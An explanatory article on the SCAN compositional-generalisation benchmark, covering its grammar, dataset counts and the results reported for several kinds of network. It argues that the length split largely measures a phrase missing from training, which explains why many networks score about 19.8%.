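# SCAN and the Length Split: How a Test of Generalisation to Longer Sequences Was Solved, and What It Did Not Measure

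## What is SCAN, and what was it built to test?

SCAN is a benchmark for neural networks. It consists of 20,910 short commands in simplified English, each paired with the sequence of actions that carries it out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP, and "jump left" with LTURN JUMP, a left turn and then a jump. A network learns from some of these pairs and then has to write out the actions for commands it has not seen. Brenden Lake of New York University and Marco Baroni of Facebook AI Research introduced the benchmark in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). The name stands for "Simplified version of the CommAI Navigation tasks", after an earlier set of tasks for artificial agents. Every SCAN command has exactly one correct response, which was not true of the CommAI tasks, so SCAN can be treated as a translation problem.

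SCAN was built to test whether a neural network can handle new combinations of parts that were all present in training, an ability usually called compositional generalisation. For example, an English speaker who learns what the made-up verb "to dax" means can immediately act on "dax twice" without ever having heard the phrase. A network with the same ability would get "dax twice" right after learning "dax" on its own and "twice" from other verbs.

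Lake and Baroni had a practical reason to ask. Neural networks by then dominated machine translation, where most sentences are new to the system, so they had to be generalising somehow. But they also needed enormous numbers of examples. A learner with a rule for "twice" needs to see a new verb only once, while a learner without the rule needs to see it in many combinations. Lake and Baroni suspected that the lack of such rules partly explained why the networks needed so much data.

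In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) pointed out that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They called this property of minds systematicity, and explained it by saying that thoughts, like sentences, have parts, and that these two thoughts have the same parts. Neural networks, as they understood them, had no such structure, so a network could learn one sentence without the other. They concluded that the mind is not a network of that kind, though such a network might be the hardware on which a symbol-using system runs. Researchers tested networks for systematicity many times over the next thirty years, with mixed results. Lake and Baroni believed SCAN was the first such test of the translation networks of the 2010s.

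### The commands and the rules for carrying them out

The input vocabulary has 13 words: the verbs "walk", "look", "run" and "jump"; the word "turn", which behaves a little differently; and "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The output vocabulary has six actions: WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN. With a bar for "or", the whole grammar fits in a few lines:

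```
command    =  clause  |  clause and clause  |  clause after clause
clause     =  phrase  |  phrase twice  |  phrase thrice
phrase     =  verb
           |  verb direction           |  turn direction
           |  verb opposite direction  |  turn opposite direction
           |  verb around direction    |  turn around direction
verb       =  walk  |  look  |  run  |  jump
direction  =  left  |  right
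```

Lake and Baroni write the grammar with one-letter symbols and use indexing to place "opposite" and "around" between a verb and its direction. Their version generates the same commands.

A second set of rules turns a command into actions. In the table, u is one of the four verbs, x and y are any phrases or clauses, and square brackets mean "the actions for". The rules for "right" are the rules for "left" with RTURN in place of LTURN.

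| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk, look, run, jump | WALK, LOOK, RUN, JUMP |
| turn left | LTURN |
| u left | LTURN [u] |
| turn opposite left | LTURN LTURN |
| u opposite left | LTURN LTURN [u] |
| turn around left | LTURN LTURN LTURN LTURN |
| u around left | LTURN [u] LTURN [u] LTURN [u] LTURN [u] |
| x twice | [x] [x] |
| x thrice | [x] [x] [x] |
| x and y | [x] [y] |
| x after y | [y] [x] |

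Some SCAN commands are easy to misread. "Twice" repeats the whole phrase before it, so "jump left twice" is LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP, not a single turn with two jumps. It does not repeat anything before an "and", so "walk and jump twice" is WALK JUMP JUMP. "Opposite" means turn to face backwards and then act, while "around" means act once at each quarter of a full circle. SCAN does not simulate a walker, so an answer must match the exact sequence of actions. The only correct answer to "turn opposite left" is LTURN LTURN, even though two right turns would leave a walker facing the same way.

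Take a long command, "jump around left twice after walk opposite right thrice". It has nine words, and no SCAN command has more.

1. "After" separates two clauses and reverses their order, so the actions for "walk opposite right thrice" come first.
2. "Walk opposite right" is RTURN RTURN WALK. "Thrice" repeats that, which makes 9 actions.
3. "Jump around left" is LTURN JUMP four times over, or 8 actions. "Twice" makes it 16.
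4. The answer is the 9 actions followed by the 16, which is 25 in all:

```
RTURN RTURN WALK  RTURN RTURN WALK  RTURN RTURN WALK
LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP
```

Most of the translation from command to actions is local, in that a phrase becomes a block of actions and the block repeats. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) observe in *Jump to better conclusions* that "after" is the only rule that reorders the whole command, and that it applies at most once per command.

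### How many commands there are, and how long their answers are

The grammar determines the size of the dataset. Five words (the four verbs and "turn") can take either of two directions, which gives 10 phrases like "walk left", another 10 with "opposite" and another 10 with "around". Adding the 4 bare verbs makes 34 phrases. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) sorts the 30 phrases that have a direction into 12 templates, such as "verb around right". The grouping is natural because the grammar treats the four verbs alike.

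Each phrase can stand plain, with "twice" or with "thrice", so there are 34 × 3 = 102 clauses. A command is either one clause or two clauses with "and" or "after" between them:

102 + 2 × 102 × 102 = 102 + 20,808 = 20,910.

SCAN has far fewer distinct answers than commands. "Walk and jump" and "jump after walk" both have the answer WALK JUMP, and every command with "and" has a counterpart with "after" that shares its answer.

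The number of commands is finite because the grammar has no recursion, so no rule can apply to its own output. "Walk and run and jump" is not a SCAN command, and neither is "jump twice twice". The dax question does not need an infinite language, though critics later counted the lack of recursion as a weakness. Fodor and Pylyshyn preferred to argue from systematicity because they then did not have to assume anything about sentences of unlimited length.

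The number of actions depends on the kind of phrase and on whether "twice" or "thrice" follows it.

| Kind of phrase | Example | Number of phrases | Actions, plain | With "twice" | With "thrice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bare verb | walk | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| turn + direction | turn left | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| verb + direction | walk left | 8 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| turn opposite | turn opposite left | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
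| verb opposite | walk opposite left | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| turn around | turn around left | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| verb around | walk around left | 8 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

The number of actions for a two-clause command is the sum of the numbers for its clauses. The shortest answer is a single action and the longest is 24 + 24 = 48. Some lengths in that range never occur, because a single clause can require 9, 12 or 16 actions but no number in between. For example, no command requires exactly 23.

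The number of words in a SCAN command does not reliably predict the number of actions it requires. "Jump around left thrice" has four words and requires 24 actions, while "turn opposite left twice and turn opposite right twice" has nine words and requires 8. Commands range from 1 to 9 words, and their action sequences range from 1 to 48 actions. Lake and Baroni therefore measured length in actions rather than words when they tested generalisation to longer sequences.

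### The networks and the scoring

Lake and Baroni tested sequence-to-sequence models, which are neural networks that read one sequence and write another, one token at a time. A token is a single unit of the sequence, here a word or an action. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used this design to translate English into French, one of its first successes. Earlier deep networks needed inputs and outputs of a fixed size, so they were unsuitable for translation, where the length of the French sentence isn't known in advance.

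The model has two halves. The encoder reads the command word by word and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each word. If w<sub>t</sub> is the t-th word, the new state is h<sub>t</sub> = f(h<sub>t−1</sub>, w<sub>t</sub>), where f is a function whose details the network learns. The state after the last word has to stand for the whole command. The decoder starts from that state and writes the answer. At every step it computes a new state from its previous state and the action it has just written, and from the new state it computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive choices gives the probability of a whole output y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>n</sub> for a command x:

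p(y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>n</sub> | x) = p(y<sub>1</sub> | x) × p(y<sub>2</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(y<sub>n</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>n−1</sub>).

Many versions add attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's states for all the input words at each step, with weights that change from step to step. The encoder's final state then no longer has to hold all the information about the input.

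One of the output tokens is the end-of-sequence token, which a model emits to stop writing. Sutskever and colleagues required it at the end of every sentence because it lets one model assign probabilities to outputs of any length. For "jump twice and walk", the correct output is therefore JUMP, JUMP, WALK and then the end token. At each step the decoder chooses one of the six actions or the end token, so it has to determine the length of the answer itself.

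Newer work often replaces the two halves with a single Transformer, the attention-based network behind today's language models. In the set-up that *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes for SCAN, the command, a separator, the actions and an end token form one sequence, and the network learns to predict only the part after the separator. The task and scoring are otherwise unchanged.

SCAN uses exact-match scoring, which counts an output as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. A 48-action answer with one wrong turn scores zero, and so does an answer that is correct until it stops one action early. A score of 20% therefore means that the network got a fifth of the commands entirely right, but it doesn't measure how close the other outputs came.

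Exact match also gives lower scores on long answers than on short ones, even when a network is equally reliable at every step. Suppose a network picks the right token 99% of the time, with each choice independent of the others. The command "jump" requires two correct tokens, the action and the end token, so the network succeeds 98% of the time. A 48-action command requires 49 correct tokens, so the success rate falls to 61%. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the scoring alone should cause some decline with length.

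### Random splits and shifted splits

A split divides a dataset into training examples and test examples. A random split assigns each example to one of the two sets at random. The random split listed on TensorFlow's *scan* catalogue page has 16,728 commands for training (80%) and 4,182 for testing (20%).

Every test command in such a split is new to the network, but it closely resembles commands in the training set. Lake and Baroni give the example of "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The full command is absent from the training set, but each half appears there 83 times in other combinations. This is close to the expected number. A given clause comes before "after" in 102 commands, and about four fifths of those, or 82, should fall in the training set. The test is easier still because every command with "after" has a partner with "and" that requires the same actions. For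 roughly four in five of the two-clause test commands, that partner is in the training set, so the network has already been trained on the exact sequence of actions it must produce.

For a long time, most language-processing research relied on random splits like this. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of more than 400 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) describe how scores on random splits rose until they matched or passed human scores on many tasks. On GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 to over 90 in less than a year. Many studies then found that the same kinds of models failed on data that differed from their training data in genre, sentence structure or length. Some of the models had learned shortcuts that happened to work on the training data, and others had memorised much of it. A random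 split cannot expose either problem, because a shortcut that works on the training examples also works on the test examples.

The alternative is to make the test data differ from the training data on purpose. The probability of meeting an input x with answer y is p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x), and a shift occurs whenever this distribution differs between training and testing. In SCAN, p(y | x) never changes, because the rules fix the answer to every command. A SCAN split can shift only p(x), the distribution of commands. Statisticians call this covariate shift. SCAN is convenient for studying it because a change in the task cannot explain errors on the test set.

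Lake and Baroni made two kinds of shifted split by hand. The length split puts all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions in the training set and the remaining 3,920, which need 24 to 48, in the test set. Researchers still use this split. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) breaks down its results on it by output length. The other kind is closest to the dax question. The network is trained on "jump" as a one-word command and on every command that does not contain "jump", then tested on the other 7,706 commands that do. A companion split does the same with "turn left".

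Lake and Baroni consider the objection that the test is unfair. Statistical learning assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so a network should be expected to fail when they don't. They reply that people do generalise in such cases when the new data obey rules they already know. Anyone who can "walk around", can "jump" and knows what "and" does will manage "walk around and jump", however long the actions take. How different two sets of commands are also depends on how one describes them. The training and test commands of a shifted split look different as strings of words, but much the same to a learner that has extracted rules such as "the actions for x twice are the actions for x, two times".

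The reply is good as long as the training commands contain everything a learner needs to work out the rules. Lake and Baroni held that they did. If they are right, a low score on a shifted split is evidence that a network has not found the rules. Their networks got nearly every command right on the random split but at most about a fifth on the length split.

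## How did the first networks do on the length split and the other original tests?

In *Still Not Systematic After All These Years* (2017), the first version of their study, Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of a sequence-to-sequence model on SCAN. Training so many made it less likely that a low score came from a poor choice of settings. All were recurrent networks, which update a hidden state one token at a time. Some were simple recurrent networks, a design from 1990. The others were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) and GRUs (gated recurrent units), which have gates that control how much of the old state survives each update, helping the network retain information over many steps. The 180 versions covered every combination of these three types with or without attention, one or two layers, five layer sizes from 25 to 400 units, and three levels of dropout, a technique that switches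 off random units during training.

Training consisted of 100,000 presentations of a command with its answer, drawn at random with repeats. On the length split, a network therefore saw each training command about six times. Lake and Baroni trained every version five times per test, from different random starting weights, and averaged the scores. For each test they reported the best of the 180 versions and also the version that did best overall, an LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention. (The number of "turn left" test commands in the table follows from the grammar.)

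| Split | Test commands | Best version on this test | Best version overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 4,182 | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| length | 3,920 | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| "turn left" held out | 1,208 | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| "jump" held out | 7,706 | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The scores in the middle column are a little inflated, because the best of 180 results on a test set is partly due to luck. The overall-best network got more than 99.5% of the training commands right in every experiment here, so the low scores don't come from a failure to learn those commands.

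### The random split

The overall-best network needed little data to score nearly perfectly on the random split. Lake and Baroni retrained it on smaller and smaller shares of SCAN, keeping the number of training presentations at 100,000. With 1% of the commands (about 210), it got about 5% of new commands right. This rose to about 54% with 2% of the commands and about 93% with 4% (about 840).

That is real generalisation, since more than nine tenths of the commands the network could now carry out were new to it. But it did not have to generalise far, because SCAN has only 102 different clauses. Even the 2% training set contained every clause that the test required, on average eight times. The network had to combine familiar clauses in new pairs, which Lake and Baroni called a "mix-and-match" strategy.

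Simple recurrent networks without attention scored under 1.5%, even on the commands they were trained on. With attention, they averaged 59.7%.

### The length split

The best network on the length split was a GRU with attention and a single layer of 50 units, much smaller than the best one on the random split. It got 20.8% of the test commands right.

The overall-best network's successes were almost all on the test commands that need the fewest actions. Accuracy dropped sharply between commands that need 25 actions and those that need 26. Lake and Baroni found the drop striking because one more action should hardly matter, though they allowed that even people might fail on very long sequences. However, length may not be the cause, because every 26-action command contains a verb with "around left thrice" or "around right thrice", a construction that never occurs in the training set.

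All the test commands the network got right had eight or nine words. In the training set, answers of 20 or more actions always belong to commands of eight or nine words, so a network could learn to give long answers only to long commands. Such a network will fail on short commands with long answers, such as "jump around left thrice". The network succeeded on the test commands that most resembled its training commands, much as it had on the random split.

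Lake and Baroni also checked whether the decoder was missing correct answers that the network rated as more probable. The decoder picked the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable sequence. In almost every case, though, the network assigned a higher probability to its wrong answer than to the correct one. On average, fewer than one test command per run failed because of this way of choosing tokens. Preventing the network from ending its output too early helped more, but many errors remained.

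Lake and Baroni's example supports their claim that the test is fair. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 16 + 9 = 25 actions. The training set contains both halves, each joined to other clauses, so only their pairing is new. When each clause has a verb, joining an "around … twice" clause to an "opposite … thrice" clause always takes 25 actions, so the training set never contains that pairing. The claim is weaker for commands that contain the "around … thrice" construction, which is missing from training, because a learner has to work out that clause from its parts.

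A better training procedure did not improve results on the length split. Bastings and colleagues suspected that a fixed 100,000 presentations might train a network past the point where it generalises best, so they set aside 10% of the training commands and used accuracy on these to decide when to stop. Their GRU with attention reached 100% on the random split and 18.1% on the length split, a little below Lake and Baroni's best. The set-aside commands were as short as the rest of the training set, so good accuracy on them did not predict good accuracy on longer ones.

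### Holding out "jump" and "turn left"

The original study found an odd gap between the two commands that networks saw only on their own during training. A network trained this way on "turn left" got about 90% of new commands containing it right, but one trained this way on "jump" got about 1% right at best. In both cases, Lake and Baroni made the lone command about 10% of all training presentations to make sure the network learned it well.

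The explanation is that LTURN, the action for "turn left", appears in thousands of training answers even when "turn left" never appears inside a longer command, because "walk left", "run opposite left" and "look around left" all require it. The network therefore gets ample practice in writing LTURN before and after other actions. JUMP appears in only one training answer, the single-action answer to "jump". In one typical run, the overall-best network got only two of the 7,706 test commands right, "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice", both of which start with a plain jump and go on to something else.

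To find the cause, Lake and Baroni compared the encoder's final states, the lists of numbers that represent whole commands. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The state for "run" was close to those for "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65). The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not represented "jump" similarly to the other verbs, so what it had learned about "walk twice" and "look twice" did not carry over to "jump twice".

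The networks made strange errors even on the "turn left" test, where they succeeded. In a typical run, the overall-best network made 45 mistakes, all on two-clause commands in which one clause was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". For example, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". Lake and Baroni point out that it is hard to imagine a person who understands the first command but not the second.

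One could object that the "jump" test is unreasonable, because a word that only ever occurs alone might be a different kind of word. English has many such words, such as "hello", and nobody concludes from "walk twice" that one can "hello twice". Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, accepts that a learner could reasonably refuse to use "jump" in longer commands. In the original study, Lake and Baroni had tried to address this objection by adding a few longer "jump" commands to the training set. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own training procedure. The table gives the percentage of new "jump" commands that each network got right.

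| Longer "jump" commands in training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake and Baroni, LSTM | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 15.3 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Bastings and colleagues, GRU with attention | 12.5 | 58.2 | 67.8 | 80.3 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 99.6 |

Lake and Baroni concluded from these results that a lack of evidence that "jump" is a verb did not fully explain the network's failure. Four examples supply that evidence, but the network still failed almost completely. They expected a learner with rules to go straight from complete failure to complete success, but their network improved gradually.

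The second row weakens that conclusion. A single longer command raised the score from 12.5% to 58.2%, which suggests that much of the original failure came from the missing evidence. Lake and Baroni's network seems to have needed many examples partly because of how they built and trained it. But the scores in the second row also rise gradually, and a learner that had the rule for "twice" and knew that "jump" is a verb would not need 16 examples to get close to 100%.

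The same thing happened in a small translation experiment. Lake and Baroni trained a network on 10,000 short English-French sentence pairs, plus 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" with the translation "je suis daxiste". They tested it on eight new "daxy" sentences, such as "he is not daxy", and it translated one correctly. It got all eight right for "tired", an adjective it had seen in 80 different constructions. Bastings and colleagues ran a similar test with their procedure and got 70.8% of the "daxy" sentences right from English to French, and 54.2% from French to English.

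### Holding out combinations of familiar words

Loula and colleagues thought the "jump" test mainly measured how quickly a network learns a new word, which they considered separate from composition. So they designed splits in which the network knows every word well and only a combination is new. For example, a network is trained on "walk right", "walk around left" and thousands of other commands with "around" and "right", but never "around right" after a verb. It is then tested on "walk around right". Left and right are mirror images throughout SCAN, so the network has plenty of evidence for the answer.

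They used Lake and Baroni's overall-best LSTM and the same 100,000 presentations. They left out the matching commands with "turn", such as "turn around right", because "turn" follows slightly different rules and including it lowered the scores.

| Held out of training | Example test command | Test commands | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | jump around right and walk | 1,173 | 98.43% |
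| any verb + "opposite right" | walk opposite right | 4,476 | 47.62% |
| any verb + "right" | walk right | 4,476 | 23.49% |
| any verb + "around right" | walk around right | 4,476 | 2.46% |

The top and bottom rows differ only in whether the network was trained on "around right" with other verbs. When it was trained on "walk around right", "look around right" and "run around right", it got "jump around right" correct almost every time. When it was trained on none of these, it almost always failed, although its training had included "around" and "right" separately. The network could put a new verb into a pattern from its training, but it could not build that pattern from the separate words.

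The "walk right" row shows that a low score on the length split need not be caused by length. "Walk right" is one of the simplest commands in SCAN and needs two actions, yet a network that had learned "walk left" and "walk around right" carried out fewer than a quarter of such commands correctly. Recurrent networks therefore had trouble with new combinations even when the new phrase was shorter than the ones they had practised.

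When Loula and colleagues added the roughly 1,100 commands containing "look around right" to the training set, the network did nearly as well on "jump around right" as it had after seeing "around right" with three verbs. They then tried adding fewer of these commands. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 of them and peaked with 512. This is fast learning for a neural network, but the steady climb again looks more like the network was accumulating evidence about particular cases than discovering a rule. Its errors also suggest this, since it carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly but failed on "walk around right" alone by making one of the four turns to the left.

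### Convolutional networks

All of these networks were recurrent. By 2019 other designs did as well or better at translation, and Dessì and Baroni (2019), in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, tested one of them, a convolutional network, on SCAN. Each layer of a convolutional network combines a small window of neighbouring tokens, and a stack of layers lets information spread across the whole sequence without a running state. Dessì and Baroni used an existing translation network in which every decoder layer had its own attention, and tuned only its settings.

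The network scored 69.2% on the "jump" split and 56.7% on "around right", against 12.5% and 2.5% for the best earlier recurrent networks. On "turn left" it was nearly perfect. Part of the gain may come from size, since it had about four times as many parameters as Lake and Baroni's LSTM. Its scores also varied considerably between runs. Still, chance accuracy on these tests is practically zero, so the network had learned something that applied to the new commands.

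The network's errors were about equally common for every word in the vocabulary. This did not fit Dessì and Baroni's first guess, that it had learned some of the rules and missed others. If it had learned "twice" but not "thrice", for instance, the errors would have clustered on commands with "thrice". Changing one verb for another could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. The network carried out "jump left after walk" but failed on "jump left after run", where it left out the jump.

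On the length split the same network scored near 0%, worse than any of the recurrent networks Lake and Baroni had singled out. A convolutional network has no running state, so it needs some other way to represent the order of the tokens. This one learned a separate set of numbers for each position in the sequence. It failed because it never learned usable numbers for the later positions, which no training answer reached. Its score is therefore better evidence about that design choice than about whether it could combine the meanings of words.

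In *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, Lake (2019) found an even wider gap between performance on new combinations of words and on longer answers. He trained a network on thousands of small SCAN-like problems in which the meanings of the words changed from one problem to the next, so it had to work them out from a handful of examples held in memory. It reached 99.95% on "jump" and 99.96% on "around right". For the length split, he had it practise extrapolation on training problems that gave examples with fewer than 12 actions and required answers with 12 to 22. It still scored only 16.64% on the real test commands, compared with 7.71% for an ordinary network of the same build.

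### What researchers concluded in 2018 and 2019

Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not extract systematic rules from their training data. They also stressed the positive result, since a network that handles 93% of new commands after training on 4% of the total is plainly doing more than memorising. In a review a year later, Baroni wrote that neural networks "can be productive without being compositional". In his view, they generalise by similarity rather than by the rules linguists usually assume, and this works well enough to translate between languages.

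The 2018 study tested no human subjects, so the contrast with people was at first an assumption. For *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019) recruited thirty people online to learn a miniature language of nonsense words, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a colour three times. After studying at most 14 examples, people got 84.3% of new instructions right. On instructions that called for six circles, when no example had shown more than four, they got 72.5%. Recurrent networks trained on the same 14 examples never got above 2.5%.

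These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or did not finish the study phase. With everyone included, the 84.3% drops to 72.0%, still far above the networks. The comparison is also uneven because the adults already knew a language and the networks started from nothing. Lake acknowledges that people come to such a task with a richer starting point "in every way". The study supports the claim that people can extend rules to somewhat longer sequences, but it does not show that a person could write out 48 actions without a mistake, or that a network with a richer starting point would fail.

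Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, considered it an open question whether neural networks can learn to behave compositionally. They attributed part of the disagreement to researchers using "compositional" in different senses, and proposed separate tests for recombining known parts and for handling sequences longer than those seen in training. The SCAN results support separating the two, because the convolutional network and Lake's memory-based network both did far better than their predecessors on new combinations but remained poor on length.

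Lake and Baroni had suggested training networks on many related problems, as Lake went on to do, or building more structure into them. They also warned that special copying mechanisms might solve SCAN but be of little use elsewhere. By 2021 such specialised methods had largely solved the tests on new combinations. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) describes the "jump" and "around right" splits as solved by several of them, though still hard for conventional networks. The first special-purpose systems to score near 100% on the length split appeared in 2020, and prompted language models followed in 2022. The conclusions of 2018 and 2019 therefore apply to the networks of those years, trained from scratch on SCAN alone.

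## Did the length split measure length?

The length split only partly measured length. The cutoff of 22 actions keeps long answers out of the training set, but it also completely removes one kind of phrase that appears in four fifths of the test commands. A network can therefore fail because it cannot write long answers or because it cannot work out a phrase it has never seen, and the overall score does not show which.

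### The missing construction

"Walk around left thrice" requires 24 actions, so it never appears in training, either alone or joined to another clause. The same is true when the verb is "look", "run" or "jump", or the direction is "right", so 8 clauses are missing in total. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) pointed out this gap and reported that about 80% of the test commands contain the construction.

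The exact figure follows from the grammar. SCAN has 102 clauses, of which 8 have the construction and 94 do not. For each of "and" and "after" there are 102 × 102 two-clause commands, and 94 × 94 of them avoid the construction. The number of commands that contain it is therefore

8 + 2 × (102 × 102 − 94 × 94) = 8 + 3,136 = 3,144.

All of these need at least 24 actions, so they are all in the test set, where they make up 3,144 of 3,920 commands (80.2%). The other 776 commands (19.8%) join two clauses that both occur in training, so only the pairing and the total length are new. Lake and Baroni's example of a fair test command, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", is one of these 776.

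The 776 commands are very unevenly spread over the lengths in the test set:

| Actions needed | Test commands | Without the construction | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 336 | 328 | 97.6% |
| 25 | 448 | 256 | 57.1% |
| 26 or 27 | 960 | 0 | 0% |
| 28 | 448 | 64 | 14.3% |
| 30 | 576 | 0 | 0% |
| 32 | 448 | 128 | 28.6% |
| 33 to 48 | 704 | 0 | 0% |

This helps to explain why the accuracy of Lake and Baroni's LSTM dropped so sharply between 25 and 26 actions, and why the LSTM succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words. All 776 commands are that long, so every shorter test command contains the missing construction.

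However, the construction does not explain all of the LSTM's errors. The LSTM scored 13.8%, or about 541 correct answers, so it failed on at least 235 of the 776 commands that contain only familiar clauses.

### Scores that stop near 19.8%

Several networks with little in common have scored almost exactly 19.8% on the length split. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) collects results for many designs, including the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search. *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2020) presents a decoder that produces its answer as a tree. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) tests Transformers with relative positions, which encode the distance between tokens instead of numbering them from the start. *Compositional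 Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations* (2024) includes a similar network.

| Network | Reported by | Length split |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved Transformer | Furrer and colleagues | 19.8% ± 0.0 |
| T5-small, a Transformer, trained from scratch | Furrer and colleagues | 19.4% ± 0.8 |
| CGPS, a network with separate encodings for word meaning and syntax | Furrer and colleagues | 20.3% ± 1.1 |
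| tree decoder with a recurrent encoder | Tan and colleagues | 19.8% ± 0.0 |
| tree decoder with a more structured encoder | Tan and colleagues | 19.8% in 5 of 10 runs |
| Transformer with relative positions | Csordás and colleagues | 20% (median of 5 runs) |
| the same, with one set of weights for all layers | Csordás and colleagues | 20% (median of 5 runs) |
| a similar network from 2024 | *Sparse Tree Operations* | 19% (best of 5 runs) |

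The figures after ± are standard deviations between runs. The two scores with a deviation of 0.0 are the most informative. A score that rounds to 19.8% means between 775 and 778 correct answers, and 776 of the test commands do not contain the construction. The simplest explanation is that these networks learned to join any two clauses that appeared in training, even when the answer was longer than any training answer, and failed on every command with the missing construction.

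This is an inference from total scores. Two networks with the same score can get different commands right, so we would need a list of each network's correct answers to settle the matter. Furrer and colleagues called it a "surprising result" that the Evolved Transformer did so much better than an ordinary Transformer, which scored 0%, and they did not explain it. The 19.8% figure is not a strict ceiling either, since Lake and Baroni's best network averaged 20.8% and so must have got about 39 commands with the construction right. Many other networks scored between 13% and 19%, so they also failed on some commands made of familiar clauses.

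The tree decoder gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It starts with one list of numbers for the whole answer and splits it into two lists, each of which it can split again. Wherever it stops splitting, it writes one action, and the actions read from left to right are the answer. SCAN does not include such trees, so during training the method adds up the probabilities of all the trees that could produce the correct answer. The shape of the tree determines the answer's length, so the decoder does not have to decide after every action whether to stop.

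Tan and colleagues trained this network ten times with different random seeds. Five runs ended at 19.8%, two scored over 99%, and the other three scored 25% or more. The network can therefore learn, from the same training commands, either a solution that covers the construction or one that apparently does not.

Only 448 test commands lack the word "thrice", so a network that always failed on it would score at most 11.4%. The runs that ended at 19.8% must therefore have handled "thrice" in some commands, presumably after phrases it had followed in training, such as "walk opposite right". So Tan and colleagues cannot be quite right in suspecting that the failed runs had not learned a meaningful concept of "thrice".

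The closest thing to a command-by-command analysis is a handful of full outputs that Newman and colleagues printed. One LSTM, when prevented from stopping early, got the first 16 actions of "look around left thrice" right, which is the full answer to "look around left twice", and then made a mistake at the 17th. Another LSTM, given "run around left thrice after jump around right thrice", also switched from jumping to running after 16 actions. These are selected examples, but in both the first mistake came at the third repetition, before the answer had passed the 22-action maximum in training.

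When it was given the number of actions to write, Lake and Baroni's best network improved from 20.8% to 60.2% accuracy, so it must have got at least half of the commands with the construction right. This need not contradict the point above, because Newman and colleagues found that their own networks could complete a "thrice" by repeating the last few actions until they reached the required length. Repeating works if the construction comes at the end of the answer, because the network does not have to determine when to switch to other actions.

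In 1,512 test commands, the construction appears only at the end of the answer. These and the 776 commands without it make up 58.4% of the test set, which is close to the 58% and 61% that Newman and colleagues' networks scored when trained without an end-of-sequence token and told the length. The fit is not perfect, because every 48-action command contains the construction twice and Lake and Baroni's network still got 22.8% of them right. Even so, much of the improvement could come from repetition without any understanding of "thrice".

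### Why a small change of cutoff changes the task

If length were the only difficulty, raising the cutoff from 22 to 26 actions should make little difference, because the test would still require answers of up to 48 actions. The training set grows by less than 8%. But the number of training commands with the construction goes from none to several hundred:

| Cutoff | Training commands | With the construction | Test commands | Share of test without the construction |
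|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 16,990 | 0 | 3,920 | 19.8% |
| 24 | 17,326 | 8 | 3,584 | 12.5% |
| 25 | 17,774 | 200 | 3,136 | 6.1% |
| 26 | 18,286 | 712 | 2,624 | 7.3% |

A cutoff of 24 actions adds the 8 missing clauses, but only as standalone commands. The task then resembles the "jump" test. A cutoff of 25 adds commands that join one of these clauses to a single action, such as "walk around left thrice and jump". A cutoff of 26 adds another 512 commands, in which the other clause requires two actions.

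Csordás and colleagues report that the networks with relative positions scored 20% at a cutoff of 22 but 12% at 24, although they had trained on more and longer commands. The share of test commands without the construction fell by a similar amount. Eight isolated examples of the construction were apparently not enough to learn from. At a cutoff of 26, the version that uses one set of weights for all layers reached 100%.

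A fixed limit of 25 actions per answer could also explain the first two of these scores, but two details count against it. A network with that limit would get 784 test commands right at a cutoff of 22, which is 20.0%. At a cutoff of 24 it would get 12.5%, the same as a network that fails only on the construction. Rounded scores cannot separate these explanations. However, the networks that scored 19.8% in every run got eight fewer than 784 commands right, and the perfect score at a cutoff of 26 includes answers of 48 actions, which the limit would not allow.

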